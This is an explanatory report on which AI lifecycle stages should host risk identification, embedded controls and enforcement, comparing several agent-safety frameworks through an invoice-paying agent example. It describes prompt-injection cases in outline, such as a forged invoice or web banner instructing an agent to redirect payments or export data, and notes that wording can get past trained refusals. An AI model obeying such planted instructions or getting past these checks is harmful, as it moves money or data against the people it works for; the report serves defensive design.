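# Which AI Lifecycle Stages Should Host Risk Identification, Safety Controls and Enforcement

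## Lifecycle stages, the parties involved and the three safety functions

The AI lifecycle starts with a plan for a system and ends when the system's owner permanently shuts it down. In between, people choose what the system is for, gather data, train or adapt a model, test the result, put it to use and keep changing it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies organise safety work with frameworks that divide the lifecycle into stages and assign tasks to each, such as identifying risks, building in safeguards and making sure that people and software follow the rules.

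The division is easiest to apply when one company builds a system for one purpose and then runs it. It fits general-purpose models less well, because one company trains the model and many others use it for purposes the trainer never chose. Applying the division wrongly does more harm with agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools as well as producing text. A model's mistake in a conversation often has no effect beyond the text. In live software, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, the same mistake can delete a file, leak a secret or send money unintentionally.

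### Where the stages begin and end

A lifecycle stage is a period in a system's life defined by what people are deciding or changing. A simple division has three stages: design, development and runtime. In design, people decide what the system is for, who will use it, which model and data it will use and which tools it will have access to. In development, they make and change the data, the surrounding code and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), and they test the system before use. Runtime is any period in which the system acts on live inputs, whether or not its owner has released it to the public.

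Most published schemes divide the lifecycle more finely. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many governments have adopted, has used six phases, set out in a framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC list eight stages in standard 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). RAND, a US research organisation, uses four in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026).

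| Three-stage division | OECD, six phases | ISO/IEC 22989, eight stages | RAND, four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning and design | Inception; part of design and development | Design (including data, staff and computing power) |
| Development | Collecting and processing data; building and using the model; verifying and validating | Rest of design and development; verification and validation | Develop |
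| Partly development, partly runtime | Deployment | Deployment; re-evaluation | Deploy |
| Runtime | Operating and monitoring | Operation and monitoring; continuous validation | Operate |
| End of life | No separate phase | Retirement | No separate stage |

The placement of data varies the most between lifecycle schemes. The OECD gives it a phase of its own, while RAND and the US General Services Administration (GSA), in its guide for federal agencies, count it among the inputs to design. In the three-stage division, choosing the data is part of design, and collecting or altering it is part of development. These differences affect how a problem is classified. If an attacker inserts false records into a training set, the problem belongs to design under RAND's scheme but to development under the three-stage division.

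The boundary between design and development is also blurry. ISO/IEC 22989 combines the two in one stage, after a separate inception stage. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* puts design, data, training and evaluation into a single stage called "discover", followed by "operate" and "retire". *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) keeps design separate because planning continues long after the first model exists. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) is the nearest published match to the three-stage division. It condenses the lifecycle used by NIST, the US standards agency, into three stages: planning and design; data collection and model building, with testing; and deployment and everything after it.

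A more consequential disagreement is over whether a model can be in operation before its release. OECD distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", after it, and links the lab to risk management done in advance and the field to risk management done afterwards. RAND's "operate" stage includes a company's internal use of its own model, for example to support research or automate decisions. The definition of runtime given above is consistent with RAND's approach, so a model that helps its developer's own engineers write code is at runtime, even if no customer will see it for months. Deployment includes both development and runtime. Connecting accounts and setting permissions is development, because staff are still changing a system that does not yet act, and runtime starts with the first live input.

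Sources also differ on when a system's life ends. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in May 2024) lists seven phases, ending with retirement. According to *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI*, ISO/IEC 22989 counts replacing a model with a more advanced one as retirement, whereas *MQG4AI* itself treats it as maintenance. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes a stricter approach from a negotiating draft of the EU's AI law, under which a substantial modification would end one lifecycle and create a new system. The choice of endpoint affects whether tests of an earlier version still count for the current one. In the three-stage division, an update sends the changed part back to development, while the old version may still be running.

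Lifecycle stages can overlap. ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) uses stages to group activities that have some natural order, without claiming that the stages are fully separate in time or in the organisation. A team can build the next version while customers use the present one, and can return to design if validation fails.

The word "lifecycle" has a second, unrelated meaning in agent security. *AgentWard* (2026) uses it for the steps of an agent's operation: initialisation, input, memory, decision and execution. An agent can go through all five at runtime, during a single task.

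### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks each one against the wholesaler's purchase orders and sends the payment. Five companies are involved in this system.

- The model developer trained the general-purpose language model that reads the invoices and chooses each next step.
- The agent developer built the working product around that model. It wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools.
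- The cloud platform runs the agent on its servers and stores the logs.
- The connector provider supplies the component through which the agent reaches the wholesaler's accounting system and bank.
- The wholesaler is the deployer: it puts the system to use in its own setting and sets its permissions there. It allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to suppliers already on file and wants a member of staff to approve anything else.

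A handoff is the point at which a model, component or duty passes from one party to another. The example has several, which is not unusual. ISO/IEC's process standard allows for separate organisations to own and manage any subset of the stages, and the OECD's current list of phases includes adapting an existing model to a specific task, which is roughly what the agent developer does.

Handoffs make the word "stage" ambiguous, because each part of the system has its own stages. When the agent developer starts designing the invoice product, the underlying model may already have been at runtime with other customers for a year. Anyone who says that a safeguard belongs "in design" therefore has to specify which part is being designed and who is designing it.

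The OECD and ISO/IEC both have official terms for these parties, but the terms do not match exactly. The OECD calls everyone with an active role in the lifecycle an "AI actor", including organisations that deploy or operate a system. A supplier waiting to be paid has no active role, so it is only a "stakeholder", even though a misdirected payment would hurt it early on. ISO/IEC would call the wholesaler the "AI customer" because it acquires the system. ISO/IEC's terminology standard also defines "agent" more broadly, as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner.

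### Risk identification, embedded control and enforcement

Risk identification is work that reveals how a system could cause harm, whether or not it has already done so. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model or system fail, is a clear example. A tester might email the invoice agent a bill containing a hidden instruction to pay a different account, then watch what the agent does.

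A payment log is a borderline case. Keeping the log makes risk identification possible, but identification starts only when a person reads it or a program searches it. Until then, no one may notice that the agent has paid some bills twice since March, even if the log contains everything needed to discover it.

An embedded control is a safeguard built into the data, the model's weights or the system's architecture before the system runs. For example, if the developer gives an agent no tool for adding a new payee, the agent cannot add one, and the missing tool is an embedded control in the architecture. A standing instruction is harder to classify. The developer might start every task by telling the model not to change a supplier's bank details. This instruction counts as an embedded control because it is part of the product before the first invoice arrives. But it doesn't change the weights,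 and the developer can rewrite it in a minute while the agent is working, which would be a runtime change.

Enforcement means applying a rule with the power to block, stop or penalise, without relying on the cooperation of whatever the rule governs. In the invoice system, the connector rejects any transfer above 5,000 euros that lacks a staff member's approval. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises, and this separation makes enforcement possible. The model may select a transfer of 50,000 euros, but the money moves only if the connector allows it.

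A refusal trained into a model is a borderline case that people often misclassify as enforcement. The model developer can train its model to decline requests that look like fraud, and this embedded control may work well. It is not enforcement, because only the model's output holds back the payment, and if a cleverly worded invoice changes that output, nothing else stops the payment. Similarly, human approval is enforcement when the connector holds the payment until a person has approved it, but not when the agent decides when to ask, because the rule then depends on the agent.

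One mechanism can serve as both a safety control and a means of enforcement. Engineers build the connector's check into the architecture during development, which makes it an embedded control, and the check enforces the limit each time it blocks a transfer.

### Technical, organisational and legal enforcement

The rejected transfer is an example of technical enforcement, in which software or hardware stops an action by the system. This requires no meeting or judgement at the time, and it can stop a transfer before the money has gone.

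Organisational enforcement applies to people and projects inside a company. Its main tool is the release gate, a decision point that a system may not pass until it meets stated conditions. For example, the agent developer might refuse to sell a new version until red teamers have tried and failed to redirect a payment. The wholesaler also has a gate if its finance director can stop the agent from going live.

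Many frameworks contain something like a gate. ISO/IEC allows each stage to have entry and exit criteria, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines testing and validation as determining whether a model performs well enough to deploy. If the team that built the agent can waive such criteria when a deadline is close, compliance depends on that team's cooperation. Enforcement therefore requires someone outside the team with the power to refuse.

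Legal enforcement usually targets a company with a fine or a recall, under duties that vary with the law and the company's role. A fine for a harmful payment comes after the payment, but the prospect of a fine may change what the company does much earlier. This deterrence works only to the extent that the company expects to be caught.

### Stage, function and party

Phrases like "runtime safety" and "developer responsibility" conflate the stage at which work happens, the function it serves and the party that does it. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* offers a way to separate them. It holds each actor accountable according to its role, context and ability to act, and describes defining, assessing, treating and governing risks as tasks that recur at every stage.

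Lifecycle stages do not correspond one-to-one with safety functions. RAND, for instance, lists evaluation and red teaming under all four of its stages. A single control can also apply at more than one stage. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) gives the example of a fairness limit that requires the rate of favourable decisions to differ between groups by less than 0.10. A company can check this limit during training and again in live operation, so the paper's proposed record format lets one control carry both stage labels.

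Which party is responsible is also a separate question. For the 5,000-euro limit, the wholesaler chooses the amount, the agent developer builds the setting, and the connector provider's software applies the limit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that the record of every agent action should show who authorised, configured, executed and validated it, and who could repair it. For a single payment to a supplier, a different party could fill each of these five roles.

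Chen and colleagues distinguish the stage at which a failure becomes visible from its origin stage, where the condition that enabled it entered. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the failure becomes visible at runtime, when the money leaves. But the agent developer may never have designed a check that compares the bank details on an invoice with those on file. The wholesaler may have granted the agent wider permissions than the job needed when setting it up. Or the model's training may have left it prone to obey instructions it finds inside documents. Each of these causes would need a different repair by a different company, and if a report recorded only "runtime failure", none of those companies would have a reason to begin.

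## How published frameworks divide the work between stages

A framework can tie a safety function to a lifecycle stage in two ways. Exclusive assignment limits the function to one stage. For example, a policy might allow red teaming only before release. Assignment by emphasis means the function matters most at one stage but continues at others. A company that confuses the two may see red teaming listed under "testing" and conclude that it can stop red teaming on release day, when the listing was only meant to show that most of the work comes before then.

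A framework's number of stages doesn't indicate which kind of assignment it makes. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a seven-stage lifecycle framework in 2024. Among more recent frameworks, RAND's has four stages, a set of principles from a 2026 international meeting in Singapore has three, and a framework from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera has two phases. AGENTSAFE, from three IBM employees, has nine components, and several span more than one stage.

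### Attacks in a sandbox, defences in production

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) set out NVIDIA and Lakera's framework for companies that use agents. They argue that testing a model on its own is not enough, because new risks can appear once a developer connects the model to tools, memory and other agents. Even a harmless error by the model can become dangerous if a later step acts on it.

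Their framework therefore surrounds the working agent with other AI agents that test and protect it.

- The attacker tries to make the working agent fail. For example, it plants hidden instructions in documents that the agent will retrieve, or passes badly formed values to the agent's tools.
- The evaluator examines the record of each run, including the intermediate steps. It measures things like how often the agent picks the wrong tool or follows a planted instruction.
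- The defender protects the same points that the attacker targets. It restricts tool permissions, checks that the values passed to a tool are within an allowed range, and removes or quarantines suspicious content.
- A global safety agent would oversee the whole workflow. Before release it would run attacks that span several components, and in production it would apply the organisation's policies everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues leave this agent to future work.

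In the risk discovery phase, the attacker and the evaluator work in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from outside systems, because a successful attack has real effects. To test the invoice agent, its developer would connect a copy to a fake mailbox and a fake bank. The attacker would plant a forged invoice, and the evaluator would check whether the agent called the payment tool and which account number it used. Ghosh and colleagues found that a single language model acting as judge was sometimes wrong, so before release their evaluator combines several model judges with fixed rules and human review.

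The production phase starts when the developer removes the attacker and takes the system out of the sandbox. The developer embeds defences at the points that proved weakest during discovery. The evaluator keeps running and compares what the agent does with what it was supposed to do. It alerts a person when an action crosses a risk threshold that staff set during discovery. The system can also respond by undoing a step, switching to read-only mode or retrying with a cleaned-up input. Critical and irreversible steps should go to a human.

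After release, the company repeats the discovery phase at intervals. An agent can respond differently to the same input depending on what is in its memory and what is happening around it, so the initial tests will miss some risks. A risk assessment can also become obsolete soon after the team finishes it if the model, a tool, the surrounding code or the setting changes. For example, if the wholesaler connected its invoice agent to a second bank, it would have a reason to repeat the tests even if the model were unchanged.

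In this framework, the attacker comes closest to being assigned to a single stage, because attacks happen only in the sandbox. They can still continue after the product is on sale, when a copy of the agent goes back into the sandbox while the live agent keeps running. The evaluator works in both phases. Defences are also used in the sandbox, earlier than the two-phase description suggests. Ghosh and colleagues published records of 10,796 runs of an NVIDIA research assistant, some with defences switched on and some without. Comparing such runs lets a developer measure whether a defence works before relying on it in production.

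### Carrying one risk from design to runtime and back

Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) use the term "static guardrail problem" for cases where an organisation certifies a system as responsible once and then assumes it will stay that way. This is a poor assumption for an agent that can run code or trade by itself. Their framework, *AGENTSAFE*, instead proposes a cycle of nine components.

| Component | What it contributes | Main stage |
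|---|---|---|
| Agentic scope and capability profiling | A register that links each of the agent's capabilities to the harm it could cause | Design |
| Guardrails | Sandboxes, minimal permissions and machine-readable rules for using tools | Development, then runtime |
| Evaluation | A bank of test scenarios based on the register | Development |
| Enact and monitor | Continuous checks of the agent's plans and tool calls | Runtime |
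| Triage and interruptibility | Graded responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off | Runtime |
| Socio-technical governance | Named responsibilities, and a written safety argument before release | All stages |
| Attribution and auditability | Signed records that connect each action to the plan behind it | Runtime, for later audits |
| Fallbacks and recovery | Restricted modes that keep part of the service going after a fault | Runtime |
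| Evidence and continuous improvement | Findings from attacks and incidents, used to revise tests and rules | Runtime, then development |

The stage labels in the table apply the three-stage division. Khan and colleagues themselves speak of design, runtime and audit controls.

Khan and colleagues use the example of a hospital agent that helps clinicians with diagnosis. During design, the team records in the risk register that the agent could leak the patient files it has access to. The team then writes a rule that lets the agent read files but not change them, and limits which data the agent's access keys can reach. Before release, testers run scenarios that try to make the agent leak data and measure whether the guardrails prevent it. After release, a rules engine checks each query and blocks any request for a patient who isn't assigned to the clinician asking. The engine can only apply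 rules that somebody has written, so what it blocks depends heavily on which risks the team identified during design.

Findings from deployment also feed back into earlier stages. Red teams keep probing the agent after deployment, and the team adds each successful attack to the scenario bank. The team also uses monitoring records to revise the rules and guardrail settings. If the hospital agent stops summarising one patient's file and starts querying the entire database, the monitoring software halts it and flags the behaviour for review. The team then uses the incident record to revise the tests, adding one that the next version must pass.

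This cycle works only if the people who see a problem at runtime can get the tests and rules changed. Khan and colleagues ask for a responsibility chart for every deployment, but the clinicians, IT staff and compliance officers in their hospital example could all have the same employer. In the invoice system, the wholesaler would notice a strange payment, but the agent developer would own the scenario bank.

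Khan and colleagues also report no results yet, only a plan to validate AGENTSAFE with 50 to 100 scenarios per agent. Their paper is a useful, detailed account of how design and runtime controls could inform each other, but it provides no evidence that agents governed this way cause less harm.

The two frameworks also differ over test attacks after release. Ghosh and colleagues confine attacks to the sandbox, while Khan and colleagues want red teams to probe the deployed agent continuously. If they mean the live system, a successful attack on the invoice agent could send real money to the wrong account. A sandboxed copy avoids this danger but may not have the same permissions, suppliers and stored history as the agent the wholesaler uses.

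### Ten principles, placed where they matter most

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting of AI scientists, companies and government bodies, which led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The group adapted its three lifecycle stages from international standards.

- **Design and development** contains least privilege (the agent has only the access its current task needs), traceable identity (others can establish which agent acted and on whose behalf) and auditability (investigators can reconstruct what it did).
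- **Testing and deployment** contains validated deployment (the conditions for release match the agent's autonomy and setting), adversarial resilience (the agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks) and multi-agent stability (failures do not build up and spread as agents interact).
- **Operation and monitoring** contains runtime assurance (the agent still has the properties that testers confirmed), interruptibility (people can pause, redirect or stop it and reverse its actions), legibility (people can understand its decisions) and human oversight (people make the decision at defined points, depending on the risk).

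The group warned readers not to treat these stages as rigid or mutually exclusive. Engineers developed the standard stages for models with fairly clear boundaries between development, validation and deployment. Agents blur those boundaries because they take many steps in varied settings with little supervision, and tests before release poorly predict how they will behave. The group kept the familiar stages anyway so that its principles would fit the laws and standards they were meant to inform. It saw the stages as a coordinating structure that shows where people can reduce risk. The group placed each principle at the stage where it thought the principle mattered most, but the work of finding, assessing and reducing risks continues through every stage.

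The group openly assigns each principle to the stage where it puts the most emphasis, and the details are consistent with this. Least privilege is listed under design, but the agent's access also has to change as its task changes, which can happen only while it is running. Adversarial resilience is listed under testing, but the group recommends that developers continue red teaming as the agent's capabilities evolve.

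The placements are less consistent than the warning suggests. Auditability is under design and interruptibility is under operation, yet both depend on mechanisms that developers build early and other people use later. A developer has to write the logging software before an investigator can read a log, and build the stop mechanism before an operator can use it. A principle's stage can thus reflect either when developers build the mechanism or when people use it. A company that consulted only the "operation" list after launch could discover that its agent has no reliable way to be stopped.

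The group stressed design because developers settle the basic architecture at that stage, and adding meaningful controls can become much harder after deployment. It also found the most agreement on design, both among governance frameworks and in what companies already do. Testing and deployment had fewer established practices. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a test of effectiveness, because companies can copy one another's controls without knowing how well they work. The group called its own findings exploratory. The principles do not cover how to retire an agent safely, or agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.

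### Controls that recur at every stage

RAND repeats more across stages than the Singapore group does. Its guide covers the security of AI systems in general, including agents, and sorts security measures into 15 control families. Eleven of these families appear in all four of the guide's stages.

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven families, including red teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
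| Output monitoring and safety checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure deployment processes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Besides evaluation and red teaming, the families found at every stage are access control, data governance, secure development environments, model integrity, supply chain security, secure storage, input validation, network boundaries, logging, and incident response. Each of the 15 families appears in at least two stages. Design has 12 of them, development 13, deployment 14, and operation all 15.

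RAND calls repeating safeguards across stages "intentional redundancy" and gives two reasons for it. Staff have to apply the same safeguard differently at each stage, and a gap at any stage can undermine the whole system. Testing, for example, changes from stage to stage. RAND recommends red-team campaigns during training to test the model and make it more robust. During evaluation, it recommends simulated attacks, malformed inputs and attempts to break into the surrounding environment. Once the model is in use, it recommends regular security assessments. Access control also changes, from restricting who can reach the model and its environment during training to protecting the keys and credentials that connect a finished product's model to other software.

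Even the four exceptions are less strict than they look. RAND's table leaves development out of "runtime monitoring and anomaly detection", which makes sense for a model that isn't running yet. But its guidance for development includes watching for anomalies in the training loss, a measure of the model's errors as it learns, because an unusual pattern may indicate poisoned data. So development does include anomaly detection, but the table counts it under some other family.

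This repetition is unsurprising because the families are so broad. Almost any work on an AI system fits partly under "data governance and provenance" or "logging, auditing, and observability". Narrower categories would probably leave more gaps in the table. The table also doesn't show how much of the work belongs at each stage. RAND ranks controls by how much risk they might reduce, based on a weighted sum of known threats, but only within each stage. A security team can therefore use the ranking to decide what to do first in development, but not to decide whether a week of red teaming is worth more in development or in operation.

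### What the frameworks assign

The four frameworks are easier to compare when their contents are sorted by safety function.

| Framework | Risk identification | Embedded controls | Enforcement | Type of assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Attacks in a sandbox before and after release; evaluation also in production | Defences placed where discovery found weaknesses | By the defender, in production | Exclusive to the sandbox for attacks; by emphasis for the rest |
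| Khan and colleagues | Risk register in design; scenarios before release; red teaming afterwards | Guardrails based on the register | By a rules engine, at runtime | By emphasis, with a feedback cycle |
| Singapore principles | At every stage, with attack testing placed under testing and deployment | Mostly under design and development | Mostly under operation and monitoring | By emphasis, stated openly |
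| RAND | At every stage | At every stage | At every stage, for example through access control | Repeated, with no emphasis on one stage |

All four frameworks include risk identification both before and after release, so none of them supports limiting it to design or development.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the frameworks sort different kinds of things. Ghosh and colleagues assign specific pieces of software to phases, and a developer can remove software on a particular date. Khan and colleagues assign activities, which have a natural order but can recur. The Singapore principles are mostly properties that an agent should have, such as being interruptible, and a property has to be built, tested and then maintained. RAND's control families are broader still. The narrower the item, the easier it is to assign it to only one stage. For example, a framework can sensibly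 require developers to remove the attack software before connecting the agent to a real bank, but it can assign red teaming to development only as an emphasis, because red teaming can recur in later stages.

Ghosh and colleagues restrict attacks to a sandbox because the attacks are dangerous in themselves. That concern doesn't apply to most other safety work. Reading logs, reviewing permissions and checking inputs carry no comparable danger, so there is little reason to forbid them at any stage.

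### Where laws and policies place AI risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks and responses to them, sorted laws and policy documents by the OECD's six lifecycle phases. Mentions of risk were most frequent for deployment and for operation and monitoring, and less frequent for data collection and processing. The group concludes that current governance prioritizes later controls over early intervention, and suggests paying more attention to risk when developers collect and process data.

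The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents in the archive as of 23 March 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* summarises a pilot in which the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

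Six documents are a small basis for trusting more than 1,000 classifications, and the researchers know of specific errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model tends to report that a document covers a topic when the text merely contains governance language, and it advises treating the scores as broad patterns, not precise measurements. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scoring rules, under which a document covers "governance failure" only if it explains how governance might fail. Describing a committee or a reporting duty is not enough. The model classified this category so poorly that the MIT AI Risk Initiative says nobody should rely on the category's apparent place among the most covered risks. A systematic validation study was still under way when the map appeared.

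Counting mentions also gives a passing reference the same weight as a full set of duties, and a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues used the same classifications to study 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents. Of these, 332 mentioned security vulnerabilities in AI systems, but only 73 (22% of the 332) described measures against them in detail.

The MIT researchers' description of governance as "post-hoc" may also overstate how late the required work comes. Deployment begins before runtime, so a law that requires testing before launch could count towards "deploy" even though it demands early action. Most of the documents are American, and the archive usually leaves out general laws that affect AI without being about it. Privacy laws, for example, can restrict what data a developer collects without mentioning AI. Leaving such laws out may explain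 some of the apparent neglect of the data stage.

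## How to choose the stage for a control

When choosing the stage for a control, it is better to start from the failure it should prevent, and where that failure begins, than from common practice. Frameworks and laws show where organisations already put safety work, but that is weak evidence that a control belongs at one stage rather than another.

### Where a failure starts and where it shows

A failure can become visible long after its cause entered the system, as with the forged invoice. Chen and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which stage such a failure belongs to.

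One way to divide the lifecycle is into four stages. Creation covers the training data, objectives and range of actions that shape a model before release. Deployment connects the model to real tools, accounts and permissions. Operation is live use, and maintenance covers later changes to the model or the software around it. In the three-stage division into design, development and runtime, creation spans design and most of development, deployment is the last part of development, and operation is runtime. During maintenance, the changed part goes back to development.

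Chen and colleagues assign each problem to the earliest stage at which someone materially introduced it or could still have constrained it. In their example of an agent's memory, the choice to keep a lasting memory belongs to deployment, misuse of that memory during a task belongs to operation, and a memory fault that follows an update belongs to maintenance.

Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on each supplier. A forged email might plant a false account number in the notes, and the agent might use it a month later. Or the notes might be accurate, but a new version of the model might misread them. Either way, the wholesaler would see a payment to the wrong account, but the forged email calls for checking what enters the notes, and the misreading calls for testing the model before each update.

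The words "could still have constrained it" are broad. The agent developer could have prevented both wrong payments by giving the agent no memory, so someone reading them literally could blame the deployment stage for everything. Chen and colleagues avoid this by also asking which stage was the main source of the problem, which takes judgement. They describe their framework as a heuristic, not a formal causal model, and accept that some incidents will fit more than one category.

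One rule for choosing controls is that the best one is usually the earliest that still affects how the failure happens. For example, a spending limit set before launch is early, but it does not stop an agent from emailing price lists to a stranger.

Applying this rule requires knowing how the failure happened. Chen and colleagues imagine an agent that has to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner on the page tells it to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files to the cloud, nobody has to approve an upload, and the data leaves. They consider three explanations:

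- The agent adopted the banner's instruction as its goal. The most direct controls keep the user's instructions separate from text the agent merely reads, and vet the tools that supply such text.
- The agent still meant only to download the invoice, but its broad permission and the missing approval step let an unsafe export go through. The remedy is narrower permissions and a check immediately before each action.
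- No attacker steered the agent, which simply interpreted its task too broadly and exported extra files. Tighter task limits and a request for confirmation would help most.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that excessive helpfulness, gradual drift from the goal and an attacker's influence can produce similar behaviour, and that investigators need better records to tell them apart. But the company doesn't always have to identify the cause. Downloading an invoice doesn't require general permission to upload files, and removing that permission would have blocked the upload in all three cases.

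### The case for acting early

People who want controls placed early usually argue that early choices limit later options, late repairs cost more, and safeguards built into the design are more likely to keep working than safeguards added around it.

The claim about early choices follows largely from how people build software. If the agent developer routes every payment through a connector, the wholesaler can later add a limit, an approval step or a list of blocked accounts there. If the developer instead gives the agent the bank password, the wholesaler has nowhere to add these controls unless someone rebuilds the product.

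Training may also limit later choices, though less visibly. Chen and colleagues suggest that if developers reward a model for finishing quickly in few steps, but not for stopping to confirm, it may learn to favour convenience before it has access to a live account. This is their inference from research on training rewards, not an experimental result. Such a habit could go unnoticed until someone gives the model real authority.

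### Whether late repairs cost more

The premise that mistakes cost more to correct later comes from software engineering, where it dates to 1976. Its best-known source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. A widely copied chart adapted from the book shows the cost of correcting a mistake in the requirements rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, when users try the product. The usual explanation is that later work depends on earlier work, so changing one sentence in the requirements may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

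There is less evidence for this claim than its reputation suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation it found back to Boehm's book or related works. It found only nine sources that reported evidence from real projects, and other researchers could no longer get the underlying data. A 2004 report on NASA projects had a table of nine sets of figures, supposedly from studies of the effect, but only one set came from real project data and four came from made-up examples.

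Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed, so that the result included the time to find a defect as well as to fix it.

| Where the defect entered | Median time when removed early | Median time when removed late |
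|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in testing of single units |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in system testing |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing |
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing |

Only planning defects showed a statistically significant increase, which was threefold. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the traditional effect is not a general law, although it may still occur in some projects.

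Their result doesn't rule out a moderate increase in repair time when fixes are delayed, because repair times varied so much. For requirements defects, the slowest tenth of repairs took at least 126 minutes in system testing, compared with at least 42 minutes in requirements review. The data also exclude repairs made after delivery, when customers are already using the software. Half of the projects lasted 61 days or less, and all of them used the Team Software Process, a method designed to reduce risk early and developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The study did not separate severe defects from minor ones.

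Menzies and colleagues think the old claim may still hold for basic architecture. Their example is an aircraft carrier, whose overall design is very expensive to change, although engineers can revise its radar display software more freely. For the invoice agent, the wholesaler might need only minutes to lower the payment limit from 5,000 to 2,000 euros at any stage, but taking the bank password away from an agent whose code depends on it could take much longer. The cost premise is therefore a good reason to settle the architecture early, but it gives little reason to finalize every setting before launch.

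Repair time also leaves out the damage done before the repair. A failure that takes ten minutes to fix is still expensive if the agent has been paying a fraudster for three months. This damage depends more on how quickly someone notices the failure than on the stage at which it began.

### Remove the hazard, then guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers have long had an order of preference for safeguards. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) lists five kinds of measure, from most to least effective. The table gives examples for the invoice agent.

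| Measure, most effective first | Example | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | The agent has no tool for adding a payee | The tool staying absent after updates |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | The agent pays from an account holding one week's budget | Staff keeping the balance low |
| Add an engineered safeguard | The connector blocks unapproved transfers above 5,000 euros | The check working on every transfer |
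| Add a warning | Software alerts staff when an invoice shows new bank details | Somebody reading the alert in time |
| Rely on procedures and training | Staff phone the supplier before approving new details | Staff making the call every time |

In a machinery standard, ISO (2003) explains that protection inherent in a machine is likely to stay effective, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or people can bypass it, and users may not follow instructions. The Department of Defense applies the same reasoning to its probability ratings. Its lowest rating means that an accident cannot happen, and training or warnings cannot reduce a hazard to that rating. For the most severe hazards, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

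The EU's machinery rules, as Certifico reproduces them, require manufacturers to follow a similar sequence "in the order given". The closest counterpart in the EU AI Act is Article 9(5), which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of these systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers certain information and, where appropriate, training.

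Article 9(5) implies that design comes before added controls, because those controls address the risks that remain, though it doesn't contain the words "in the order given". But the provider must give deployers information even if better design has already removed most of the danger.

The order of precedence ranks measures by effectiveness, not by lifecycle stage. The connector's payment check operates at runtime and ranks third in the table. A company that reads the order as "prefer development to runtime" could mistake such a check for a sign of poor design.

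Some AI safeguards are also added early without being inherent in ISO's sense. Before launch, developers train models to refuse some requests, but the right wording can get past a refusal, so this training counts as reducing the risk of a bad payment rather than eliminating it.

### The case for acting late

At the design stage, people have to guess how others will use the system. They may not know which tools the deployer will connect, how staff will phrase their requests or which suppliers will send blurry photos of invoices. Much of this becomes clear only once the system is in use.

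Risk management rules for both weapons and AI allow for this. The Department of Defense expects accident reports and user feedback to reveal new hazards after a system enters service. The same information may also show that a known risk is higher or lower than people thought, so it can justify removing a control as well as adding one. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, and later to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data.

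Connecting an agent to real tools changes the risk as well as revealing it. Chen and colleagues point out that the same model's risk profile changes when a deployer gives it different permissions. If the invoice agent's model occasionally misreads account numbers, a product that only summarises invoices will produce a bad summary, but one with access to a bank account could send money to strangers. The model developer could measure how often its model misreads numbers, but not the loss to a wholesaler that had not yet bought the product.

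The Department of Defense asks engineers to consider how severe the harm from software could be and how much control the software has over hazardous equipment, both of which they can know in advance. It warns that they can't estimate the chance of a software failure from historical data, as they can for hardware, because most software is specific to one application. If software acts with no possibility of intervention and could cause critical or catastrophic harm, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

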